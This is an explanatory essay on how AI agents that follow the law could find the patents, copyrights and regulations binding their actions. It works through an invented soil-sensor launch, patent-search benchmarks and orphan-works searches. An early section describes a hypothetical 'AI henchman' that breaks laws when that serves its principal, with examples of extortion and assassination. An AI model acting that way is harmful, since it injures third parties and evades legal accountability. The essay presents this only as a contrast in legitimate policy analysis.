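# How AI agents should act when the laws that bind them cannot be fully listed

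## Why no complete list of binding laws exists

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer on someone's behalf, such as searching the web, writing to suppliers, filling in forms and placing orders. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent can break many laws while doing such tasks, so its developers have to decide how it should behave when a task, or the easiest way of doing it, is illegal. One proposal is to build agents that obey the law even when their principals would rather they did not. Such an agent has to know which constraints apply to each of its actions. A constraint is any legal rule, or any private right such as a patent or copyright, that forbids an action or attaches conditions to it. No country has a complete list of its constraints, and for some kinds of constraint nobody could write one.

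### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal at length, beginning with loyalty. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. A law-following agent is loyal within the bounds of the law, so it refuses illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

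O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats a legal prohibition as only one more disadvantage to weigh. A henchman obeys most laws most of the time because fines, lawsuits and bad publicity hurt its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. It breaks the law when doing so serves the principal better overall. Unlike a human accomplice, it has no selfish reason to testify against its principal, and its memory may be erasable. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to want such agents, because principals would see each legal constraint as making an agent less useful to them.

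In one of their two examples, an agent extorts cryptocurrency from a sixteen-year-old. In the other, a president orders a team of military agents to assassinate an election rival. Nobody needs a list to know that acts like these are illegal. The lack of a list matters more in ordinary business, so the invented case that follows is an ordinary one.

A small company asks an agent to launch a soil-moisture sensor, a probe that farmers push into the ground and that sends readings to a phone by Bluetooth. The company wants to sell it with a booklet of old farm photographs that the founder found at an estate sale. The agent has to settle the design with a manufacturer, get the booklet printed and open sales in the United States and Germany.

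Nobody in this story wants to break the law, but the two kinds of agent would handle the photographs differently. A henchman would reason that the photographer is probably dead and that the heirs will probably never see the booklet, and it would send the files to the printer. A law-following agent would treat the copyright itself as a reason not to print without permission. But it can act on that reason only if it knows the copyright exists, and at first it knows no more about this than the henchman does.

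Much of the earlier writing on law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would translate a small, fixed set of rules into code before the machine went into use. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has made this assumption outdated, because current models can search for statutes and read them in ordinary language. They propose giving the agent a general disposition to follow the law and letting it find the applicable rules, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. The developer then doesn't have to list the laws in advance, but the agent still has to identify the ones that apply to each action. There are four separate reasons why it cannot be sure it has found them all.

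### Four obstacles to a list

**Constraints are scattered.** The sensor transmits by radio, so the Federal Communications Commission's equipment rules apply to it in the United States. Its lithium battery is subject to rules on transporting hazardous materials, which come from a different part of the government. California has its own statute on the security of connected devices, and Germany requires producers of electronic equipment to register before they sell any. No index lists every rule that governs a soil-moisture sensor across agencies, states and countries, although each rule is public and a lawyer who knew where to look could find it in minutes. Someone who has found several of the rules therefore has no sure way to tell whether any are missing.

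**Some legal constraints exist without registration.** Copyright in a photograph begins when the photographer takes it, with no official act. The Berne Convention, the copyright treaty that most countries have joined, forbids its members to make the protection of foreign works depend on registration. The US Copyright Office does keep a registry, but a picture's absence from it often doesn't show whether the picture is protected. Suppose a photographer took two pictures on the same afternoon, and the owner published one in the United States in 1950 but never published the other. Copyright in the published picture ran out after 28 years unless someone renewed it, while copyright in the unpublished one can last until seventy years after the photographer's death. The prints themselves may not show which is which.

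**Some are not public yet.** Patents are listed in registries, but late. A patent office normally keeps an application secret for eighteen months from the first filing, and an applicant who files only in the United States can ask for secrecy until the patent is granted. Suppose a competitor applied in March 2026 for a patent on a way of correcting moisture readings in salty soil, and the company's sensor, which happens to use the same method, goes on sale that June. The application would normally be published in September 2027, so no search on launch day could find it. It binds nobody until the office grants the patent, but from then on each further sale in that country infringes, even if the company's engineers thought of the method themselves.

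**Some laws have no settled content until a court applies them.** The law of negligence requires the company to take reasonable care, but nobody can tell from the rule alone whether that includes testing the sensor in salty soil before telling farmers to water by it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that such standards are found throughout the law. Most scholars hold that negligence should depend on what a precaution costs and how well it prevents loss. But jurors, according to research discussed in the proceedings, give much more weight to how common the precaution is, and language models asked the same questions tend to do the same. So a company that skips a cheap and effective test because none of its competitors runs it might satisfy a jury but be negligent by the scholars' standard. Earlier cases and industry standards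 narrow the range of likely answers, but not enough to list in advance what the law requires.

Law comes from few kinds of source, but those sources can contain an enormous number of rules. In the same proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues count law's small set of authoritative sources (constitutions, statutes and case law) among its advantages over morality as a guide for AI. That comparison is fair, since no body has the standing to publish the moral rules. But even reading every statute would not reveal individual patents and copyrights, each of which is a private claim on one particular thing.

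### The attempt to list federal regulatory crimes

Scattered rules should be the easiest of these to deal with, since someone could in principle collect them. The United States has been trying to collect them for one narrow category, crimes committed by violating a federal regulation.

People have repeatedly tried to list all federal crimes and given up. In the early 1980s, Justice Department officials spent two years on the task and stopped after finding 3,000, as Larkin and Seibler (2017) recount in *Taking Stock of Federal Regulatory Crimes*. A senior official remarked that anyone trying to find them all would have to die and be resurrected three times. The Congressional Research Service later abandoned an inventory too, according to the R Street Institute's *New Executive Order Offers Promising Solutions on Regulatory Overcriminalization*.

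Outside estimates vary widely. Larkin and Seibler cite one count from the 1990s of 10,000 federal regulations that carry criminal or civil penalties, and another of 300,000 that the government may enforce criminally. The broader category has the smaller number, so the two counts cannot have used the same method. The R Street Institute gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000. R Street and the Heritage Foundation, which published Larkin and Seibler's paper, are think tanks that campaign against the growth of such crimes, and the high figures are best read as rough guesses by interested parties.

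Criminal offences are hard to list partly because the penalty for breaking a regulation is often in a separate statute, and the regulation itself doesn't identify the breach as a crime. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a regulation against the unauthorised disclosure or use of its non-public information. The penalty, up to ten years in prison, comes from a general federal criminal statute. To count such offences, someone has to match every regulation with every statute that might punish a breach of it.

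On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the Code of Federal Regulations has more than 48,000 sections and 175,000 pages. The order says that probably not even the Justice Department knows how many crimes the code contains, and it mentions an estimate of hundreds of thousands. It gave each agency a year to list all its regulations that carry criminal penalties, with the range of penalties and the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. Agencies were to send these lists to the White House budget office, post them on their websites and update them at least once a year. New rules that carry criminal penalties should say so in their text.

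The Nuclear Regulatory Commission released its list of criminal regulatory offences on 27 April 2026, in a report titled *Executive Order 14294* (2026). The Justice Department followed a day later, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the OCC published theirs on 8 May. Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports dozens of offences at the CFPB and one at the OCC, the rule on non-public information. The Environmental Protection Agency also published its list on 8 May, with offences arranged under eleven statutes, from the Clean Air Act to the Toxic Substances Control Act, according to Liskow's *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026). That list could matter to the sensor, because the agency uses the Toxic Substances Control Act to restrict certain flame retardants found in plastic casings.

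The Justice Department's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) lists 62 offences. The department says the number is low because it mostly enforces crimes enacted by Congress and seldom writes regulations. To compile the list, it told its components to give priority to offences that it has enforced, has threatened to enforce or intends to enforce. This is sensible for an office with limited staff, but the offences most likely to be missing are dormant ones, which are still law although nobody has charged them in decades or plans to. Such a list is closer to a guide to the risk of prosecution, which an AI henchman would want, than to what a law-following agent needs.

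The order is easy to misread in the same way. It "strongly" discourages criminal enforcement of any offence that an agency has left off its list, and it directs the attorney general to consider whether an offence is listed before opening an investigation. But it repeals nothing, and under its closing section it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that broke an unlisted regulation could hope for leniency but could not claim that the regulation no longer applied.

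Larkin and Seibler had proposed a single online database. The order requires only separate lists on separate websites, and although the budget office receives all of them, no combined list was known as of early December 2026. A combined list would still omit crimes that Congress defined directly in statutes, regulations that carry only civil penalties, and the immigration and national security rules that the order exempts. It would also omit state and foreign law and all patents, copyrights and contracts. It would give the company with the sensor only some of one country's scattered rules, and it would not address the other three obstacles.

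A complete list would also need constant updating. Federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025 alone (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*). Software already helps with this. *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey, 2026) draws on a platform that takes in documents from the government's daily gazette and breaks each rule into single duties, recording who must or must not do what. A current AI system can read 175,000 pages of regulations, which no citizen can, so volume will probably matter less each year. But reading faster won't help it identify unregistered copyrights or secret patent applications, or know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable.

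### Two trades that manage without one

Businesses and libraries have had to act under these conditions for a long time, and both have worked out routines for it.

A company about to launch a product can commission a freedom-to-operate search, which looks for patents in force that the product might infringe. The searcher breaks the product down into its technical features and compares them with the patents' claims, the numbered sentences that define what each patent covers, in every country where the company plans to make or sell the product. The result is an opinion about risk. A company that has its own patent may still need the search, because a patent only entitles its owner to stop others. The sensor company could hold a valid patent on its probe and still infringe someone else's patent on the way the probe corrects its readings.

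Libraries, archives and publishers face a similar problem with copyright. An orphan work is a work under copyright whose owner nobody can identify or locate. Photographs are a typical example because prints often carry no name. The law still protects the right-holder (the person whose patent, copyright or other private right an action may infringe), but there is no one to ask for permission. Some legal systems and licensing schemes let a user go ahead after a diligent search for the owner. A work's orphan status depends on what people know, so it can change. For example, a photographer's granddaughter may come forward with the negatives a week after a booklet containing the photograph goes on sale.

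### What the proposal leaves open

These routines are methods for finding laws. The designer of an AI agent must still decide what the agent should do with a partial and uncertain result, and O'Keefe and colleagues say they have not worked this out. Three of the ten questions on their research agenda directly concern agents that lack a complete list of the laws that bind them.

The proposal for law-following agents does not require them to obey every law. Refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking, and the proposal suggests that requiring total compliance may be too burdensome. It treats the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law as most important, and presents the case for law-following agents as strongest in government. A patent on moisture readings and the copyright in an anonymous farm photograph are far from that core, so it is unclear whether an agent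 working for a small private company must respect them as strictly as the law against fraud.

An agent facing an uncertain case could rely on its own reading of the law or try to predict what a court would decide, and O'Keefe and colleagues see difficulties with both. Outsiders also need some way to tell an honest effort to interpret the law from a clever rationalisation. With the photographs, the agent is uncertain before it starts interpreting the law, because it may not know who took them, when, or whether anyone published them.

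O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an AI agent may take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. They tentatively answer "probably not 'never,'" at least for some laws. An agent that insisted on certainty could not launch the sensor, because it could never rule out a secret patent application. Designers who let an agent take some legal risk have to say how much it may take and on whose behalf.

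## Searching for the patents and rules that bind an action

The agent launching the soil-moisture sensor cannot ask a patent office which patents cover the sensor, because patent offices classify patents by invention and a product usually contains many inventions. Patent searchers therefore look for patents that might cover each part of the product. An AI agent can follow the same procedure with few changes, and researchers have begun to measure how well agents do it.

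### From the product to a list of patents

*Tool 5 Freedom to Operate*, a guide for inventors from the United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO, starts the search with a description of what the company will sell, where and when. The agent then splits the sensor into features: two metal electrodes, a circuit that turns their signal into a moisture reading, corrections for temperature and salt, a Bluetooth link, a battery that lasts a season, and an app that tells the farmer when to water. Each feature needs its own search, because one patent may cover a combination while earlier patents still cover the parts. Under the terms in the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *Freedom-to-operate search*, the customer must identify the essential features before the office takes on a job, and the searchers usually look for each one separately.

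A patent applies only in particular countries. The company plans to sell in the United States and Germany, so the agent must search for patents there and in the country where the factory is, because making a patented product infringes just as selling it does. For Germany, the agent must search two registries, since both the German office and the European Patent Office grant patents that have effect there. A patent normally lasts at most twenty years from filing, so for a launch in June 2026 the agent can skip nearly everything filed before June 2006.

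The agent then searches for each feature in several ways, since any single way misses patents. Keywords fail when the drafter chose unusual words. The drafter of a patent on the electrodes might have written "apparatus for dielectric measurement in porous media" and never mentioned soil. Patent offices also give every patent codes from an international classification, and a search under the code for analysing materials could catch that one. The agent can also list the companies that already make soil probes and go through the patents they own. When a close patent turns up, the patents it cites and the later ones that cite it are worth reading too, and they often supply new keywords for another search.

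Some of the patents and applications a search returns will bind nobody. Owners let patents lapse by not paying renewal fees, courts revoke some, and applicants abandon applications. An owner may have kept a patent in force in the United States but let it lapse in Germany, so the agent has to check its status in each country. The agent can set a lapsed patent aside, but it still has to check whether another patent covers the same feature. It should put pending applications on a watch list.

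After comparing the remaining patents with the product, the agent records which databases it searched, the search terms and dates, and why it rejected each close patent. A lawyer can then check the work, and the next search can start from it. WIPO advises people who are not lawyers to report technical findings and avoid legal language. What a company writes down matters because, in the United States, knowing about a patent can raise the damages for infringing it. Every redesign can also add a feature that nobody has searched for. WIPO recommends a first search while the product is still a concept and cheap to change, and a new one at each later stage of development.

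### Comparing one claim with the sensor

The comparison itself follows what US patent lawyers call the all-elements rule. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element of the claim, as Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, sets out. Suppose the agent finds a US patent in force that claims a soil-moisture sensor "comprising" the four elements in the left-hand column below. (The patent is invented.)

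| Element of the claim | The company's sensor | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| A probe with two electrodes | Two steel electrodes | Yes |
| A temperature sensor in the buried tip of the probe | Temperature sensor in the handle, above ground | No |
| A processor that adjusts the moisture reading for temperature | Chip in the handle that does this | Yes |
| A radio transmitter that sends the adjusted reading to a phone | Bluetooth | Yes |

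The sensor lacks one element of the claim, so it does not literally infringe it. The salt correction the company added makes no difference, because "comprising" means that the claim covers any product with the listed elements, whatever else it has.

The company could still lose under the doctrine of equivalents, which lets a court find infringement if the product replaces an element with something that does substantially the same job in substantially the same way, with the same result. The patent's owner would argue that a temperature sensor does the same job in the handle as in the tip. The company would answer that air temperature swings through the day while soil temperature changes slowly, so its product's correction works differently. The patent's history might settle the dispute. If the applicant added "in the buried tip" to get the patent past the examiner, the owner usually cannot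 argue later that the patent also covers a sensor in the handle. This analysis covers only one claim, but a patent often has several independent claims, and infringing any of them is enough.

According to Koomullil, fully comparing one patent claim with one product can take tens to hundreds of hours of expert work. Searchers do this only for the few patents left after a quick read.

### Why some risk always remains

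Practitioners do not promise to find everything. Heinz Mueller, a patent expert at the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property, writes that the goal is to find everything relevant, but that even highly skilled searchers cannot do this. Their searches therefore leave the company with some residual legal risk, meaning how likely it is to breach a constraint that the search missed or somebody misread, and how much harm the breach would do. This risk depends partly on how much the customer will pay for the search.

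The result of a patent search also depends on what the client tells the searcher. Mulligan and Lee (2013), in *Scaling the Patent System*, cite a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2011. A patent attorney had checked a deep fryer without finding the patent it infringed. The client had copied the patent owner's fryer and had not told the attorney.

No search, however much is spent on it, can find applications that patent offices have not yet published. Mueller counts one patent or similar application filed every 14 seconds, or more than 2.2 million a year. At that rate, about 3.3 million filings are less than eighteen months old on any given day, and many of them are still secret. The competitor's March 2026 application, on correcting readings in salty soil, is still secret when the sensor goes on sale in June. A repeat search in December 2027 would find it, along with nearly every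 other application filed before the launch, but by then the company would have been selling the sensor for eighteen months.

The claims can also change after publication. Applicants reword them during examination, and in the United States an applicant with a pending application can file another based on the same description, with new claims written after a rival's product has appeared. An agent that reads a published application knows what the applicant described, but can only guess which parts of it a patent will cover.

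### Patents with and without an index

How much a search misses depends heavily on the technology. Mulligan and Lee call a collection "indexable" if anyone can file and retrieve its items by a standard description. Land can be indexed by location, words by spelling, and chemical patents by formula. A researcher can enter a molecule into a database called STN and get the patents on it, so a drug company's search would cost about the same if the number of chemical patents doubled.

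Software has no equivalent of a chemical formula to search by. Mulligan and Lee give the example of a patent, filed in 1983, on a kiosk that would make digital music tapes in shops. The text refers to "point of sale locations" and does not mention personal computers or the internet. The owner later sued companies that sold software and documents online, in litigation that lasted more than seven years. An appeal court had to decide, among other things, whether a buyer's home could be a point of sale location, and it ruled that it could. A lawyer doing a keyword search on behalf of an online shop would probably not have found this patent.

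Mulligan and Lee argue that without an index, the only reliable method is for a person to read every patent in the relevant classes. The work for each company grows with the number of patents, and the work for the whole industry grows with the number of patents multiplied by the number of companies. This is manageable in a small field. They count 301 US corkscrew patents over twenty years, and estimate that about forty attorneys could check all of them against the products of 1,500 makers in a year. The sensor's electrodes may belong to a field nearly that small, but the app belongs to a larger one.

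Even chemical patents may be getting harder to search. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Patent Searches Need Upgrade to Match Modern Innovations* (2026) argues that inventions made with AI often don't fit the usual assumptions about how applicants describe and claim drugs, and that traditional freedom-to-operate analysis is no longer adequate for the industry.

### Two million attorneys, or twenty-one thousand

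Mulligan and Lee estimated what it would take for every US company that writes software to check each year's new software patents. They assumed 40,000 new patents, 600,000 companies and ten minutes for each comparison:

- 40,000 patents × 600,000 companies = 24 billion comparisons
- 24 billion comparisons × 10 minutes = 4 billion hours
- 4 billion hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 2 million attorneys

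At $100 an hour, the bill would be $400 billion a year. They call that figure highly speculative, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too high, because the United States had only about 40,000 registered patent attorneys and agents. They also think partial searches wouldn't solve the problem, because if a company finds and licenses half of the patents it infringes, the owners of the other half can still ruin it.

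In *Are There Too Many Patents to Search?*, Sichelman (2015) called Mulligan and Lee's $400 billion estimate "simply ridiculous". Sichelman, who had founded a software company and later read thousands of patents as an attorney, thought that most take a few minutes to rule out. If 90% take six minutes, 9% take an hour and 1% take two hours, the average is twelve minutes, slightly longer than the ten minutes used in the $400 billion estimate. The one-hour figure that Sichelman objects to comes from a simplified example earlier in Mulligan and Lee's article. Sichelman's lower cost comes from counting fewer companies and fewer patents.

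| | Mulligan and Lee | Sichelman |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that need to search | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Patents each must review per year | 40,000 | 3,500 |
| Minutes per patent | 10 | 12 |
| Hours per company per year | about 6,700 | 700 |
| Attorneys needed | 2 million | 21,000 |
| Cost per year | $400 billion | $8.4 billion |

Sichelman gets to 3,500 patents by starting from 50,000 new ones a year, assuming that a good search discards 90% as irrelevant, and removing another 30% because they have lapsed, belong to a portfolio or are already licensed or easy to license. Sichelman cuts the number of companies from 600,000 to 60,000 for a different reason, which is that companies that write a little code for their own use are hardly ever sued, though they may well infringe a patent. A company can sensibly save money on that basis, but an AI henchman reasons the same way. A law-following agent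 can't leave a patent out of its search just because a lawsuit is unlikely. With all 600,000 companies included, Sichelman's other numbers give 210,000 attorneys, about five times as many as there were. Sichelman doubts that so many companies write software, but Mulligan and Lee make the stronger argument on this point.

The 90% cut is harder to judge. It works if the discarded patents are irrelevant. Sichelman supports it from experience but gives no count of the relevant patents that such searches discard. Mulligan and Lee think that keyword searches discard many. The two sides disagree about recall, the share of applicable constraints that a search finds.

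Cheap AI lowers the cost of searching patents. If an agent could compare one patent with one product for ten cents, a company could check all 40,000 of a year's software patents for $4,000, whereas Sichelman allowed $140,000 for reviewing 3,500. Reading all of the 2.5 to 3 million US patents in force would cost $250,000 to $300,000, too much for the sensor company, but it would need only a few technical classes. The shortage of attorneys, which made the original calculation so striking, would no longer determine whether a search is feasible. The agent still could not read the secret applications or be certain what a phrase like "point of sale location" covers. Researchers can test whether an agent recognises the right patent when it reads one.

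### What AI agents find

The closest test to the sensor's case comes from *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from PatSnap, which sells patent search software. *PatentAgentBench* collected 60 cases in which a court had found that a product infringed. It gave agents the product's technical features and the country, and asked for the patents that might block the product. The agents had one tool, a commercial patent search service, and could analyse up to 100 patents. An agent passed a case only if it returned every patent the court had found infringed and marked each one as high risk.

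The best agents passed 55% of the cases. The highest average recall was 75.4%, so even that agent missed about a quarter of the patents in a typical case. The harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, made a large difference. The model GPT-5.6-Sol passed 45% of cases in one harness and 28% in another. A long list of candidates did not guarantee that the right patent was on it. For a folding scooter, Claude Opus 5 ranked the right patent first in one harness but missed it in another, where it returned 100 candidates.

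These scores probably overstate the agents' ability, because the descriptions came from court records, which concentrate on the features in dispute. Someone launching a sensor does not know which feature will cause trouble. The test also cannot include patents whose owners never sued. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues did not give the cases to professional human searchers, who might not have done better, and developers have since released newer models.

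Agents also make mistakes in the element-by-element comparison. In another part of the benchmark, they judged whether a document disclosed each technical feature of a patent or technical text. The best agent was right about 74% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four rows of the table for the invented sensor patent right less than a third of the time. One agent read an extra requirement into a feature of a siphon and wrongly marked the feature as absent. In a freedom-to-operate search, an agent that made the same mistake would clear a product that infringes.

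The agents did far worse at searching for registered designs, which protect a product's appearance. None passed more than one of 80 cases. They had to describe a picture in words and search with that description, and one mistook a metal tool for hair-thinning scissors. The company should not rely on such an agent to clear the shape of the sensor's casing.

Researchers have also tested agents on novelty searches, which look for anything published earlier that resembles an invention, including expired patents and scientific papers. In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,000 US patent applications and a collection of about a million patents and 52,000 papers. The best agent's searches found 48.7% of the documents that the human examiners had cited, but its final report used only 32.4%, leaving out some of the right documents it had found. A low score matters less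 here than in a freedom-to-operate search, because a different earlier document may defeat the same application just as well, while every patent in force binds separately.

The size of the collection also affects how much a search finds. Many patent search tools use embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents are close together. Djemmal, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings*, tested several on 75,000 documents. Their own model put 87% of the citations most relevant to novelty in its first 100 results, and another, PatEmbed-Large, put 82% there. On the million patents of Wang and colleagues, PatEmbed-Large found 46%. The tests differ in other ways, but a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the relevant ones. Shorter lists of results miss even more. In *Benchmarking Patent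 Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of 22 models, the best one put about 24% of the relevant documents in its first ten results.

In all of these tests, agents or models searched and then looked at a limited number of results. None read every patent in a technical class, the method that Mulligan and Lee considered reliable and that falling costs have made possible. That method should find more patents, although the errors in claim comparison suggest that it would still miss some. Until someone tests it, an agent's report of "no blocking patents found" justifies only some confidence.

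### Statutes, regulations and contracts

Much of the procedure also works for public law. The agent can use its list of features from the patent search to find regulations. The Bluetooth link leads to the radio rules, the battery to the rules on transporting hazardous materials, and the casing to the limits on flame retardants. The agent can again narrow the search by country and date, and it must again check whether each rule is in force. But it also has to describe the company's activities and size, because a search based only on the hardware would miss some laws. Consumer protection law applies to advertising that the sensor saves water, privacy law applies to storing the farmers' locations, and some duties depend on how large the company is.

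New rules are easier to anticipate than patents, because patent applications can stay secret for eighteen months. US federal agencies normally have to publish a new rule at least thirty days before it takes effect, and they usually publish a proposal well before that. An agent that watches the official gazettes can therefore often learn of a rule before it takes effect.

The element-by-element comparison works for part of a statute. California's law on connected devices applies to a device that can connect to the internet, even indirectly, and that has an internet or Bluetooth address. The agent can check the sensor against those elements. But the law also requires "reasonable" security features, and the agent cannot use a table to determine whether a four-digit passcode is reasonable for a moisture sensor. A company does not literally infringe a patent claim if its product lacks one element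 of the claim, but it does break a regulation if it performs only three of the four duties the regulation imposes.

Contracts also bind the company, and no public registry lists them. The founder may have promised a former employer the rights to later inventions, or the radio chip supplier's licence may forbid certain uses. The agent has to ask the company about these contracts, because their terms are in its files or in somebody's memory. Even asking may not help with the old photographs, because the founder does not know who took them.

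## Deciding when a search has been diligent enough

Suppose the booklet has forty photographs. Six of the prints have the stamp of a studio in Salina, Kansas, on the back, and the other thirty-four are unmarked. An agent could spend an afternoon or a year looking for the right-holders. Patent law offers no stopping point, because a company that infringes is liable however carefully it searched. For orphan works, lawmakers in several places have tried to define a good enough search so that they can give some legal protection to users who have made one. Their definitions, together with one well-documented failure, are a good guide to when an agent may stop.

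### A flexible standard and a list of sources

In 2006 the US Copyright Office proposed that a user who wants this protection should first make a "reasonably diligent search" for the owner and be able to prove it. Sigall (2006), in *Orphan Works*, explained to a Senate subcommittee why the Office had not listed the steps of such a search. Orphan works range from untitled photographs to obsolete computer programs, and search tools differ between industries and change over time. The Office wanted courts to judge each search by its circumstances, including how much information is on the copy itself, how old the work is, whether anyone ever made it public, whether public records mention it, whether the author is still alive and how the user intends to use it.

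By these factors, the company should make a fairly thorough search, because it is selling the booklet and the photographs make up most of it. The six stamped prints also give the agent somewhere to start. It can look up the studio in old city directories, find out who ran it and look for that person's will.

Nine years later, the Copyright Office's *Orphan Works and Mass Digitization* (Amer and Weston, 2015) kept the flexible standard but named four things a search should cover: the Office's online records, other reasonably available sources on authorship and ownership, "technology tools" (with expert help where reasonable), and suitable databases. A user could skip one only if consulting it would be unreasonable in the circumstances, and would also have to follow any other lead likely to identify the owner. Someone with an unmarked photograph would still have to search as far as the little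 information allowed. The Senate passed a similar bill in 2008 but the House did not, and Congress has not enacted the 2015 version either.

The European Union's Orphan Works Directive of 2012 lists sources for each kind of work in an annex, and member states must require searchers to consult at least the relevant ones. For a picture printed in a book, these include library catalogues, associations of publishers and authors, and the databases of picture agencies and collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many owners. The search normally takes place in the country where the work first appeared, and a public database records the result. The company could not rely on the directive, which benefits only libraries, museums and similar institutions with a public mission and does not cover loose photographs. But an agent could use the annex as a model for its own list.

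A searcher can consult every source on a list and still ignore the stamp on the back of the print. Under the flexible standard, that search would probably fail, but a user who followed every lead would learn whether the search was enough only if an owner sued. Users still seem to prefer flexibility. Sigall was surprised that most user groups opposed binding rules on how to search, and the Berkeley Digital Library Copyright Project later told the Copyright Office that flexible factors were better than a single rule for everyone.

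An AI agent has less reason to share that preference. A long list is burdensome largely because of the staff time it takes, and an agent can query a database at little cost. A list also makes the agent's work easy to check. It makes sense to give an agent both a list it must complete and a duty to follow any lead the list does not mention.

### What a search costs

Cornell University's library set out to digitise 343 books that were in copyright but out of print. According to Amer and Weston, it spent more than $50,000 in staff time and could not identify or locate the copyright owners of 198 of the books, or 58%. That is about $146 a book, or a little over four hours each if staff time cost $35 an hour. A British Library study of 140 books, published in 2011, also found that searching by hand took about four hours a book. With ARROW, a European system that searches library catalogues, lists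 of books in print and collecting societies' records together, the staff needed less than five minutes a title. The EU directive's annex includes ARROW among its sources.

These figures show roughly what careful searching costs, but not whether the EU or the US standard is cheaper, because both libraries did this work before the EU directive existed and Congress never enacted the US standard. A fixed list makes the cost predictable, and software like ARROW can reduce it. The flexible standard sets no upper limit on the cost, because each lead may produce another. Amer and Weston also found that the foreign schemes they examined that require a diligent search were rarely used or covered very few uses.

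Searching for forty photographs at four hours each would take 160 hours, a month's work for one person, for a booklet that comes with a moisture sensor. The total might be lower, since prints from one estate probably share a history. But photographs are harder to trace than books, which at least have a title page. Sigall pointed out that the Copyright Office's registration records are text and mostly include little about what a picture shows. A searcher who has only the print may therefore not find the photographer, even if the photographer registered it.

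### The HathiTrust list

HathiTrust is a partnership of research libraries that keeps scans of their books, nearly ten million of them by 2011. One member, the University of Michigan, had been leading an effort to check which American books published between 1923 and 1963 were still in copyright. CBS News reported that more than 135,000 had been reviewed and that about 46% of those were still in copyright. In 2011 Michigan began looking for orphans among these roughly 62,000 volumes. It planned to let students and staff read an orphan online if their own library had a printed copy.

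In the screening described in *Resource Packet on Orphan Works* (Adler, Band and Butler, 2011), checkers tried to contact the author or publisher named in each book. They also consulted search engines, online booksellers, the shared library catalogue WorldCat, library cataloguing records and the Copyright Office's online records. More than one person reviewed each book. If they found nobody, the library listed the book publicly as a candidate for 90 days and would open access if no owner had come forward by then. An owner who appeared later could still have the book withdrawn.

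Michigan listed 27 books in July. Several institutions added more in August, bringing the total to 166 according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, or 140 according to Publishers Weekly. On 12 September the Guild and other plaintiffs sued HathiTrust and five universities.

The Authors Guild's *Found one! We re-unite an author with an "orphaned work"* describes how the Guild's staff looked up a few names from the list just before filing, expecting at best to find some obscure literary estate. They typed "book author" and the name J. R. Salamanca into Google, and the first page of results included an interview from 2000 that mentioned a literary agent. They found the agent's number in an online phone directory and called, and the agent's wife confirmed that he represented Salamanca. All this took about two and a half minutes. Salamanca was a retired University of Maryland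 professor. The listed novel, *The Lost Country*, had been the basis of an Elvis Presley film, and Salamanca had signed an e-book contract for another novel that same month.

The Guild then published the whole list and asked its readers to help. Price (2011), in *University of Michigan Suspends HathiTrust Orphan Works Project…Promises a Reboot*, reported that within days they had found the owners, or leads to the owners, of 50 of the 166 books (30%). Four of the authors were alive and two of the books were in print. Not every lead was good. The Authors Guild's *Orphan Row Update* lists as a "strong lead" that an author's papers are in the New York Public Library, but a library can hold someone's papers without owning the copyright.

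The checkers should have found some of the owners in sources they were supposed to consult. Copyright Office records showed that the novelist James Gould Cozzens had left his literary estate to Harvard. A book from 1933 had been available in a new paperback edition since 2009, and the procedure included checking online booksellers. According to Publishers Weekly, the Copyright Office also had a renewal on file for *The Lost Country* from December 1986, so somebody still cared about the novel 28 years after it came out. The checkers seem to have carried out these steps badly or overlooked the results, and a longer list of sources would not have helped.

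On 16 September, four days after the lawsuit, Michigan suspended the project and admitted that "our pilot process is flawed". John Wilkin of the university told Publishers Weekly that most of the listed books were probably orphans, but the librarians no longer had any confidence in the system that had picked them. No student had seen a page of the books. Michigan promised to continue with a better procedure but never did. Aaron explains in *The Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* that when a federal court ruled for HathiTrust a year later, it did not decide the orphan works claims because they were not yet ripe. No court has therefore ruled on whether the search was diligent enough.

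The project's staff expected mistakes and meant the 90 days to catch them. In a way this worked, but the burst of corrections came only after a lawsuit had put the list in the news. *U. of Michigan Publishes Q&A About Digitization Efforts* (Price, 2011) quotes the university as saying that the attention had a "salutary effect" because it had brought owners to light. But the library had not warned the public to expect errors and had not involved authors' groups closely enough in checking the list.

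### "No owner found" and "no owner"

The checkers had found no owner for any book on the list, and the library acted as though there probably were none to find. Whether that was reasonable depends on the search's recall, meaning the share of findable owners it finds. An empty result is strong evidence if the search finds nearly all of them, but very weak evidence if it misses a well-known living professor with a literary agent. Michigan could have measured recall privately by trying the procedure on a hundred books whose owners it already knew.

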